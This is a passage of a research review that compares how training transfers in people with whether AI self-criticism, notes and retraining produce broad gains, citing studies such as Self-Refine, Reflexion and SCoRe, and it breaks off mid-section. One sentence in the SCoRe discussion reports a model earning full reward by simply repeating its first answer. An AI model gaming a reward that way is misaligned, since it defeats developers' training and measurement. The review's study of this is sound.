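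*Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (2021) tested 170 students immediately after critical-thinking training, after three weeks and after nine months. Scores rose after the training and again after a delay. In *Easier Said Than Taught*, a review of studies mostly published since 2010, Yang (2026) takes this as evidence that the effect of instruction can last for months, but not that students will apply what they learned to another task. Yang concludes that teaching critical thinking within a subject produces near transfer, but that far transfer remains hard to achieve.

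### A tutor for planning

The students in those experiments learned general principles and then had to work out how to apply them. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a computer tutor that corrected people while they were deciding, which is about as direct as metacognitive training can be.

In the game, a player guides a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves, collecting or losing money at each stop. The amounts are hidden, and revealing one costs a dollar. The player can win or lose up to 4 dollars at the first stop, 8 at the second and 48 at the last, so a sensible player looks at the end points first and plans backward. Because players must click to reveal an amount, the program can record how they plan as well as where they go.

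The tutor works as follows:

1. For every state of knowledge *b* (what the player has revealed so far) and every possible next step *c*, the program calculates *Q*(*b*, *c*), the expected final result if the player takes that step and plans perfectly afterwards.
2. When the player takes a step, the program compares it with the best one available: loss = (highest *Q* for any step) − (*Q* for the step taken).
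3. If the loss is more than zero, the player has to wait, and the wait is longer for worse mistakes. Meanwhile, the screen shows what the player should have done.

A second group received feedback only on their moves, such as that they should have gone left, and a third received no feedback. After ten practice rounds, everyone played without help. Callaway and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is the score expected from random choices and 100 is close to the best possible. They recruited new people for each experiment.

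| Test after training | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A larger flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The flight-planning game a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The flight-planning game had five steps instead of three and a different story, but it looked much like the training game, and almost all of the benefit carried over. The road trip in the fifth experiment was a harder test. Participants played a travel agent who had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport. They looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a slow search engine, and they paid for every second online. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so planning backward was again the best approach.

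People who had trained with the tutor scored about 8 points more than those who had practised without feedback, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They scored about 3 points more than the group with feedback on moves, but that difference was not statistically significant. The tutored group checked an airport hotel first in 46% of the rounds, compared with 39% in both of those groups. In the original game, nearly everyone who had the tutor learned to plan backward.

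The effect was small even though participants had help applying the lesson. Before the road-trip task, they all read that the game was a metaphor for life and answered questions about how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound on what to expect in real life, where nobody presents the two tasks together. In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. They had learned a specific way of planning, but apparently not how to tell when it was worth using.

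### What the successes have in common

In the clearest successes, people learned a definite method and the new problem called for it, even if the subject or setting had changed a good deal. The law of large numbers applies to a colleague's bad meeting as much as to a laboratory example. Planning backward suits the spider's web, the flight and the road trip because the largest differences come at the end in all three. None of these experiments gave people a new method for problems that needed a different one.

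Most of the successful training combined a statement of the rule with worked problems or practice. Schalk, Saalbach and Stern (2016), in *Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles*, taught undergraduates the rules of formal logic in several ways and tested them on varied problems, immediately and a week later. Students who compared two examples side by side did better than students who saw them one after the other. Giving students a formula with a single example was surprisingly unsuccessful. Comparing examples may make it easier to separate the rule from the details of each example.

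The tutor's success also depended on the program having information that the player lacked, namely the best next step. In the sixth experiment, neither the waiting penalty nor the explanation was enough alone, but together they raised scores from 75.8 to 87.5. A student reviewing her own work has neither the penalty nor the explanation unless someone supplies them.

### Whether practising thinking must help somewhat

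niplav wrote the 2024 review for a writer on the forum LessWrong who goes by Raemon. In "Feedbackloop-first Rationality", Raemon had proposed training people on exercises with quick, clear feedback so that they would get better at problems nobody yet understands, such as AI alignment. Several readers doubted that the skill would transfer. He answered that it would be very strange if deliberate practice, metacognition and general tools together produced no detectable improvement. Casual attempts might fail, he allowed, and success might take twenty years, but he did not believe that a capable and well-funded group that kept refining its methods would get nowhere.

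He is right on the narrow point, since critical-thinking courses, statistical training and the planning tutor all had detectable effects. niplav's review also covers a year-long decision-making course for 895 Venezuelan pupils, held four days a week, which raised scores on three general ability tests by 0.43, 0.35 and 0.11 standard deviations. Those results are better than any from brain training, but niplav could not tell what the comparison course involved, and the smallest gain was on the Cattell test, which uses shape puzzles much like those in the brain-training trials. After about 20 hours of reading, niplav concludes that far transfer is hard to achieve but possible with a lot of effort, with typical effects of about 0.3.

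The planning tutor is close to the well-designed attempt that Raemon had in mind. It was based on an exact calculation of the best strategy, corrected each mistake as it happened and was tested in a series of experiments. The gain on the road-trip task was 0.18 standard deviations. Training lasted only ten rounds, so more practice might achieve more, but Abrami found that longer courses did no better than shorter ones, so there is little reason to count on it.

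Other arguments in the discussion came from experience. One reader had noticed that martial-arts teachers could pick out beginners who had done dance, yoga or gymnastics, but not those who had played football or run track. This is good evidence of transfer between activities that share balance and body control, and it also shows the limits of that transfer. Raemon had three people try a puzzle game, and a keen mathematician far outplayed the others. Another reader objected that people who are already clever may be more likely to take up mathematics, a problem that also affects comparisons between chess players and non-players.

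Raemon's position was more modest, and the evidence supports it better. He mainly wanted to improve judgement across related technical fields, and thought weak transfer would be enough for that. The experiments on statistical reasoning suggest that a well-chosen method can help in several fields at once. They leave open whether learning such a method is better than spending the same time on the field itself, a question one reader raised. Callaway and colleagues favour direct practice, and suggest avoiding the far-transfer problem by giving people feedback on the real decisions they want to improve.

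That advice doesn't help with problems where nobody can yet say what a good decision is, and Raemon cared most about those. The most promising method in niplav's review, error management training, has the same limitation. Trainers encourage learners to make mistakes and think about them. A meta-analysis covering 2,183 people found that this beat training that avoids errors by 0.44 standard deviations, and by 0.80 when learners had to adapt what they had learned. The advantage appeared only when learners could clearly see that they had made a mistake. The studies taught people to use software or to program, so the new tasks were not very different from the old ones.

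## Why training stays local in people, and which causes apply to AI

Whether AI systems should show the same pattern depends on why training stays local in people. If the cause is the brain's fixed capacity, we can infer little about AI systems, because developers can enlarge them. But if most tasks simply have little in common, the limit should apply to anything that learns.

Psychologists have proposed at least five causes for training staying local in people, and several may affect the same experiment. Each could apply differently to a model with fixed weights that criticises its own answers, a model that developers keep retraining, and a system that looks up stored notes.

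### Tasks with few parts in common

Many nineteenth-century teachers believed that Latin and geometry strengthened the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea on small tasks. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests on similar tasks before and after. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate with rectangles, but most improved less on other shapes, and some did not improve on them at all.

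Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks share identical elements, which could include habits of thought. One participant seems to have learned to correct for a constant error in his guesses about the shapes he practiced on, and this helped with other shapes too. This correction is a small piece of metacognition, and it carried over because it was right for every shape.

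The theory is circular if researchers identify the shared elements only after they have seen transfer, as the National Academies' *Transfer* points out. In the 1980s, Singley and Anderson avoided this by writing down the elements in advance. They found that 107 rules, each linking a condition to an action, were enough to simulate a person using three text-editing programs. Some rules applied to all three programs, and others to two of them. People should learn a second program faster the more rules it shares with the first, and the results strongly supported this.

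However, the rules predicted too little transfer between editors of different types. Taatgen's *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* reports that they predicted 33% where people achieved 62%. He argues that the real elements are steps smaller than rules, such as moving or comparing a single piece of information, whatever it is about. Two tasks that look quite different could then share many of these steps, which would make far transfer possible. His theory fits the editor data better, but one of the far-transfer results he cites is Jaeggi's, which other researchers failed to reproduce.

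Tasks on the same material can also share surprisingly few skills. The National Academies describe people who learned to evaluate code in the programming language LISP, which meant working out what it would do. They got better at evaluating other LISP code but not at writing it, and people who practised writing code got no better at evaluating it. This matters for AI systems that learn to judge answers, because developers usually want better judgement to lead to better answers.

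A shared element can also be a principle. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes a 1908 experiment in which Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Explaining this to half the boys made no significant difference at first, but when the depth changed, the boys who had heard the explanation adapted better.

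This cause doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so it should apply to all three kinds of AI. A model with fixed weights can use the same routine of drafting, criticising and rewriting on any task, but finding a gap in a proof takes different knowledge from finding a loophole in a contract. A stored note is almost literally an identical element, and it helps where its content applies. The effects of retraining are harder to predict because it changes weights the model uses for every task. If Taatgen is right about how small the shared elements are, retraining could have effects well outside the subject of the training tasks.

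### Skill as stored knowledge

Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, studied what practice changes in a person. For about two years, they paid an undergraduate with an average memory, known as S.F., to repeat random digits read to him at one per second. If he got a sequence right, the next one was a digit longer, and if he got it wrong, a digit shorter. Most people can repeat about seven digits.

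On the fourth day, S.F. said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had started to treat groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to a world record for the mile. He later turned groups that could not be times into other things, such as ages, so that 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. After more than 250 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80 digits. At the start he had remembered almost none of a session's digits afterwards, but now he could recall over 90% of them, so he was clearly storing them in long-term memory.

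When the experimenters gave him consonants instead, his span was about seven. He had built a method for remembering numbers from what he already knew about running, and it did not work for letters.

Other kinds of expertise also seem to depend on specific memories. Sala and Gobet attribute much of a chess master's skill to tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which are of little use outside chess. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people checked sums that mixed letters and numbers, such as A + 2 = C. At first, each extra step through the alphabet took them about half a second. After 12 sessions it took less than a twentieth of a second, but with ten new letters they were almost as slow as at the start. Apparently they had stopped counting and were remembering the answers.

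A language model already knows a lot about most subjects that people write about. If its weights are fixed, self-criticism can help it use knowledge that it left out of its first answer, or work out what follows from that knowledge, but can't supply an unrelated fact it never learned. Retraining on checked answers adds knowledge, but mainly of methods that suit the practice tasks, so the gains from retraining should be local for this reason too. Notes are also stored knowledge, and should be as local as S.F.'s running times. But notes are much easier to share, because another copy of an AI system can consult them immediately, while a friend who had S.F.'s method explained to him would still have had to practise it.

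### Known methods that people do not think of using

A person who knows a method from one task may not use it on another task where it would also work. Gick and Holyoak (1980) demonstrated this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and are strong only there.

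Some participants first read about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he divided his army into small groups and sent them down different roads to arrive together. In one experiment, 76% of students who read this story and knew that it might help found the ray solution, compared with 8% of those who read no story.

Another experiment tested whether people would use the story without the hint. Participants memorised the story of the general along with two irrelevant stories, then received the tumour problem. Of the 12 people who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were not told this, three solved it, and two of those gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. The groups were small, but Pedone (2001) gives similar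 rates across the research: about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% after reading one, and another 50% or so after a hint.

Schalk and colleagues describe two common explanations for such failures. Learners may not have grasped the structure of the first problem, or the details of the new one may mislead them when they search their memories. The second explanation fits Gick and Holyoak's results better, since a hint that did not name the story was enough to prompt transfer.

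Two of their other findings are relevant to systems that learn from their own attempts. Some students had to solve the general's problem themselves instead of reading the solution. Of those who thought of dividing the army among several roads, only 41% went on to solve the tumour problem, even though they knew that the first problem might help. Students proposed about three solutions each, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that the useful one got lost among the others. Students also carried over bad ideas. Those who had the general send small groups one after another down a single road were more likely to suggest spreading the rays over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

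A model with fixed weights may also know a method but fail to use it unprompted, and developers can easily add a hint to its standing instructions. But the hint in the experiment pointed to one of three stories. Telling a model to use anything relevant it has learned narrows the search much less.

Retraining could teach a model to recognise when a method applies, if the practice tasks are mixed and the model has to choose a method for each. The National Academies raise the same concern about human training, because learners never practise recognising when they need a procedure if it is always obvious which one to use. A model that relies on stored notes has to search for the relevant one. Software can compare a new task with every note, but if it looks for similar wording, it may miss the note about the fortress when the new task is about a tumour.

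### Capacity that practice does not raise

Memory training was supposed to work by increasing a capacity that people use in all their thinking. If practice cannot increase that capacity, memory training cannot produce far transfer in this way, however much people improve at particular skills.

Chase and Ericsson describe a 1925 study in which Gates and Taylor gave kindergarten children 78 days of practice at repeating digits. The children's average span rose from 4.3 digits to 6.4, but the improvement disappeared within five months. Gobet and Sala say that considerable research since then indicates that cognitive training raises neither fluid intelligence nor working memory capacity.

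An apparent increase in memory capacity may be a new skill. Gathercole, Dunning and colleagues, in *Working memory training involves learning new skills*, argue that memory training teaches people new mental routines. In a meta-analysis, they found substantial transfer between tasks with the same format, such as repeating lists backwards. This account fits the shared-elements theory as well as the idea of a fixed capacity does, and it leaves open whether other kinds of training could raise capacity.

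The cause applies exactly to a model with fixed weights, because its network does not change. The model can still work through a problem in more steps or write down intermediate results, and a system with notes can keep those results for later, much as people use paper. Retraining can make better use of a network without enlarging it. The cause stops applying when developers build a successor, because they can give it a bigger network.

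### A few hours of training against a lifetime of learning

The adults in Thompson's trial practised for about 13 hours, which may have been too little to change any general ability after two decades or more of learning to think. None of the founding experiments established this explanation, and the nearest evidence comes from people who were already skilled. Taatgen describes research by Frensch and Geary in which practice at simple addition did little for people's multi-column addition. Frensch and Geary thought these people were already so good at simple addition that more practice had little further general benefit. In another experiment, on reasoning by analogy, practice at one type of problem helped less and less with other types as the practice continued.

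*Transfer Learning in Humans* gives some support to the idea that people need more training, since it attributes small to medium far transfer to courses lasting a semester or a year. In one of its examples, a study of 182 high-school students, those who took a semester-long course in geographical information systems did very slightly better on spatial and verbal problems than those who did not. But time alone is not enough. S.F. practised for over 250 hours and still could not remember more than about seven consonants, and Abrami found no advantage in longer critical-thinking courses. Varied practice may help more than a large amount of the same exercise.

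A round of self-criticism adds no training to a model with fixed weights, and a page of notes adds very little to what the model learned from its initial training on an enormous amount of text. Retraining can add much more, because a developer can continue as long as there are useful tasks and money for computing power. However, the result on simple sums suggests that if a model has already learned the general parts of reasoning, further training may mostly refine how it handles particular tasks. Gains from retraining would then become narrower as models became stronger.

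### What developers can do that teachers cannot

Developers can replace a model with a larger one trained on more data, and the new model may be better at almost everything. Reflection would account for only the part of this gain that came from the older model's work on itself. If people chose the design and paid for more computing power, the gain provides little evidence about what reflection can do.

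Developers can also run thousands of identical copies of a model on different problems and train a single model on all the results. This lets one model accumulate many local lessons, although copying doesn't make any one lesson more general.

The most important difference between people and AI models may be that a model can train on thousands of kinds of task at once. A person with time for only one course needs it to help with other tasks, but a model with such varied training may have already met something similar to most new tasks. Near transfer could then achieve much of what a person would need far transfer for. Variety may also favour methods that work on many tasks over tricks like S.F.'s, which help with only one. But someone or something has to supply the tasks and judge the answers, which is hard for work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether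 the choice was good.

### What schooling does to intelligence-test scores

Ordinary schooling is the main exception to the human pattern. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. Children with higher scores tend to stay in education longer, so the paper included only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency.

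| How the studies isolated the effect | Gain per extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Adjusted later scores for an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 |
| Used changes in the law on how long children must attend school | 2.1 |
| Used birth-date cut-offs that put children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 |

One of the studies examined a 1960s Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory schooling, starting at different times in different municipalities. Young men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, and each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 points. By comparison, cognitive training's average far-transfer gain is under two points before correction and zero afterwards.

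The gains from schooling were also fairly broad and durable. In the studies of changes in the law, the gains appeared on tests of reasoning, memory and speed, and did not shrink significantly with age. In the studies that adjusted for an earlier test, people with an extra year of schooling still scored about half a point higher at age 83. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found little sign that publication bias had produced the effect.

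The largest figure, 5.2 points, needs the most caution. It comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had checked whether those gains lasted into adulthood. In the studies behind this figure, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of school subjects, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 on other tests. They could not tell whether schooling had raised general intelligence or several separate skills, or whether the gains from successive years add up. They suspected that each further year might add less than the one before.

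Schooling may be an exception because it provides so much practice at so many things. Pupils learn to read, calculate, classify, concentrate and follow instructions, so most intelligence tests are likely to use something they have practised. The shared-elements theory can explain gains on these tests. The gains are harder to reconcile with a fixed capacity, unless they were all in particular skills.

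In AI, the closest parallel to schooling is a model's initial training. Both provide a great deal of new information from outside, on many subjects, before the learner specialises. A model that criticises its own answer usually receives no new information, and an agent that writes notes on a few failures receives little. The parallel is limited because children's brains are still developing, and educated people may go on to demanding jobs that help preserve the gain.

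Retraining on many kinds of task, with a reliable verifier, falls between initial training and reflection. It resembles school exercises that a teacher marks, so the schooling result is some reason to expect broad gains from it. That result is no reason to expect such gains from self-criticism without outside information.

### What each cause predicts for AI

| Cause in people | Prediction for AI | Evidence against the prediction |
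|---|---|---|
| Tasks share few parts | Gains shrink as new tasks need different methods, even within one subject | Equally large gains on tasks that need quite different methods |
| Skill is stored knowledge | Self-criticism helps only where the model already knows enough; notes help with similar problems | Self-criticism that reliably fixes gaps in knowledge without outside information |
| People do not notice that a method applies | Hints, mixed practice and better searches of notes bring known methods into use | Little improvement even when the model receives the right hint |
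| Capacity is fixed | Gains level off for a model of a given size, and a larger successor can go further | Steady gains, round after round, with no larger model |
| Training is small beside earlier learning | More retraining on more varied tasks brings broader gains, though less so for models that are already strong | Large, varied retraining that helps only with the practised tasks |

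## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

The simplest kind of AI reflection takes place while a model works on one question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It receives its own answer with an instruction to look for problems, and writes a critique.
3. It receives the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing wrong or reaches a set number of rounds.

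Each round takes two more calls to the model. The basic loop carries nothing over to the next question, so breadth here means whether the same routine helps with many kinds of task, and compounding would mean that each round makes the next more useful.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, with separate instructions and a few examples for each step. They asked for feedback that pointed to a specific flaw and suggested a remedy. In one example, a model wrote a program that summed the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time, criticised it as slow, and replaced the loop with the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

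The method worked well on tasks involving style and completeness. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first ones by 74.6% to 25.4%, and its score for fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence rose from 15 to 45. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models failed to detect wrong solutions, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Mathematics scores rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

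Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, based the agent's notes about its failures on a verdict after each attempt, and kept the last few notes in view. The verdict came from different places:

- In a text-based household game, the game reported when a task was complete, and a simple rule flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials.
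- In programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran its code against them. It solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without the method.
- On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only those it had got wrong.

In each case the agent had information that it could not have got by rereading its answer, though self-written tests can be wrong. But the notes also helped. On the Wikipedia questions, they added 8 percentage points more than just showing the agent its previous attempt.

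### What happened without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as revision without any outside information about whether the answer was right. They first repeated earlier experiments that used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right. They then ran the experiments without the key. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

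| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised once without it | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the options it had not yet tried would go from 75.8% to about 88% accuracy in two rounds.

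Huang and colleagues also found weak baselines, the AI equivalent of weak control groups. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. They also reran the sentence-writing task from Self-Refine with clearer initial instructions. The first attempts now scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. Much of the original gain had come from feedback containing instructions that belonged in the initial prompt.

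### Two rates and a plateau

Revision can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the change in accuracy depends on both. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that a round fixes, and *c* the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

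Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right (*a* = 0.70) and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones in each round of revision (*c* = 0.05). It loses 3.5 right answers in the first round. If it fixes 10% of its 30 wrong answers (*f* = 0.10), it gains 3 and accuracy falls to 0.695. If it fixes 20% (*f* = 0.20), it gains 6 and accuracy rises to 0.725.

Accuracy stops changing when the losses equal the gains, that is, when *ac* = (1 − *a*)*f*. Solving for *a* gives the plateau:

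*a*\* = *f* / (*f* + *c*)

With *f* = 0.10 the plateau is 0.10/0.15, or 0.667, and with *f* = 0.20 it is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. Subtracting the plateau from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

*a*′ − *a*\* = (1 − *f* − *c*)(*a* − *a*\*)

In the better case, each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the first three rounds gain 2.5, 1.9 and 1.4 points. The model stays equally good at revising, but the gains shrink because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

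The accuracy at which repeated revision levels off depends only on the ratio of *f*, the rate at which a round fixes wrong answers, to *c*, the rate at which it spoils right ones. Doubling both rates or starting from a better first answer gets the model to the same plateau sooner. If a perfect verifier protects every right answer, *c* is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%, as long as the model has some chance of fixing each error. The gains would compound only if earlier rounds improved the rates themselves. Nothing in the loop makes that likely, because the model has the same weights in the fifth round as in the first.

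Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models and eight sets of questions. They used the rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. When they altered the accuracy of the first answers, the final accuracy did not change, as the formula implies.

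The formula also explains why revision is riskiest for strong models. A round helps only if *f* is greater than *c* × *a*/(1 − *a*). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, to break even, a model with 75% accuracy must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a model with 95% accuracy at 19 times that rate. In Huang's experiment, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K questions right at first and 183 right after one round. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, so Reitich calculates that it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. Even if it spoiled 17, it kept more than 90% of its right answers.

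The two rates can change with the model, the task or the instructions. They can also change between rounds, because some errors are harder to fix than others. If the model fixes the easy ones first, *f* will fall, and the plateau will come sooner than a calculation from the first round predicts.

### Which tasks gain

Self-correction works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that included SAT problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. All five models improved, and Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%.

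The table converts some of their results into the two rates. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, which are multiple-choice here.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers spoiled (*c*) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
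| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open answers | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was excellent at criticising its SAT answers but poor at criticising its answers to the multiple-choice problems. This fits the idea that checking follows a general routine but depends on knowledge specific to each kind of problem. Across the problem types in BBEH, the gain from revision correlated at 0.65 with how checkable the answers were, as rated by two other models. In Codenames, a word game with no clearly correct move, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

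DeepSeek's gain on HLE is less meaningful than its size suggests. The model changed most of its right answers, but it started with so few that revising answers could raise its score even with little ability to identify the wrong ones.

A broader survey of open models found that revision lowered accuracy almost as often as it raised it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared first and revised answers from 29 models on three tests, though not every model took all three. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about whether a correlation implies a cause. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy still fell by about a percentage point because 89% of its first answers were right.

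The largest gains in such studies often start from suspiciously low scores. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K in Zhang's data. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Self-Refine raised the average score of several models from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but by about five points on GSM8K. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and something other than poor reasoning must have held down the first scores. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes one possible cause, which is that scoring software may not find an answer in the model's text because the model ran out of space before giving one or put it in the wrong form. If the second attempt only fixes the format, the score rises just as it would if the model had found an error in its reasoning.

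### People given the same second chance

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and models to answer questions, then look at their answers again, without any new information, and keep or change them. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the change for the five main models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. When the task was to guess the star rating that went with a film review, people's error fell by 18%, while every model's error rose, by between 5% and 29%. Newer models from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

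People changed their answers less often than the models did, but a larger share of their changes were improvements. People could also improve a model's answers, whereas the models tended to revise any answer towards what they would have said anyway. On the mathematics questions, a model's revised answer was usually no better than a fresh attempt.

This weakens the analogy between AI reflection and human training. People who train improve at the task they practise, but reviewing their work did not reliably improve the models' answers even to the same question. This failure is more basic than a failure of transfer, and it must have a different cause.

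Tao and colleagues propose that a model can't become more certain of the truth without outside information, so self-revision can only produce another sample. This is too strong as a general rule, because an SAT formula already determines which solutions work, and a model can find its mistake by calculating further. The explanation fits the film ratings much better, because the model can't calculate how many stars the reviewer gave.

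### How soon extra rounds stop helping

Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. In Self-Refine, the average score on the sentence-writing task rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds, so each gain was about half the one before. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy over five rounds was mostly flat after the first, regardless of model size or the wording of the instructions. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied a small model with 7 billion weights. Its multiple-choice answers usually settled after one round, while rewriting text to make it less offensive took about six rounds on average.

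Stronger models may run out of fixable errors sooner. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round and reached correction rates of 68% and 61%, while DeepSeek stopped improving after one round, at 20%. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which another look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model that has set up a problem wrongly is likely to misread it the same way again.

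In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), a small model checked and rewrote its answers over very many rounds and solved some competition problems that it had failed to solve in one pass. Progress was slow because each round had only a small chance of improving the answer. The small model also levelled off below what a much larger model achieved in a single pass, as the fixed-capacity explanation predicts.

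### What reasoning models add

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working, and to do it well, before giving a final answer. The working often includes remarks such as "let me check that", so self-correction seems to be part of how these models answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested how much this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 pieces of working from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, found every place where the model reached a possible answer, and examined what followed.

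More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models did more checking on easy problems than on hard ones, where it might have been more useful.

These figures leave out mistakes that a model corrects before giving its first answer, so they understate how much reasoning models correct themselves. But they do show that a model rarely makes a justified change to an answer it has already given.

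Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on worked solutions that contained different amounts of checking. They kept the total amount of training text equal, and every solution ended with the right answer. The models trained on solutions with six proposed answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Nearly all of the improvement, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers. The examples of checking had made the models better at solving problems but hardly any better at correcting a wrong answer.

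### Small models that see the right answer

If finding the error were the only difficulty, a model should do much better once it has the correct answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this in *More Yap Less Meaning*, using small models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. For each question a model got wrong, they gave the model its own reasoning and the correct answer. The model then wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with only that hint.

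Accuracy rose by just 4.4% on average, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and so couldn't turn right answers into wrong ones. Many hints were too general or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Models built for reasoning did no better than the others.

Knowing that an answer is wrong, or even what it should have been, is different from knowing where the reasoning failed. Callaway's planning tutor explained each mistake to the player, but a small model has to explain its own mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. Larger models may write much better hints, but Igitkhanian and Arakelyan did not test any.

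### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also change the two rates by training. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called SCoRe, after simpler approaches had not worked well. A model trained on examples of successful corrections still spoiled many right answers. Adding examples in which a right first answer stayed the same made one version so cautious that its revisions never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it.

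SCoRe avoids this in two stages:

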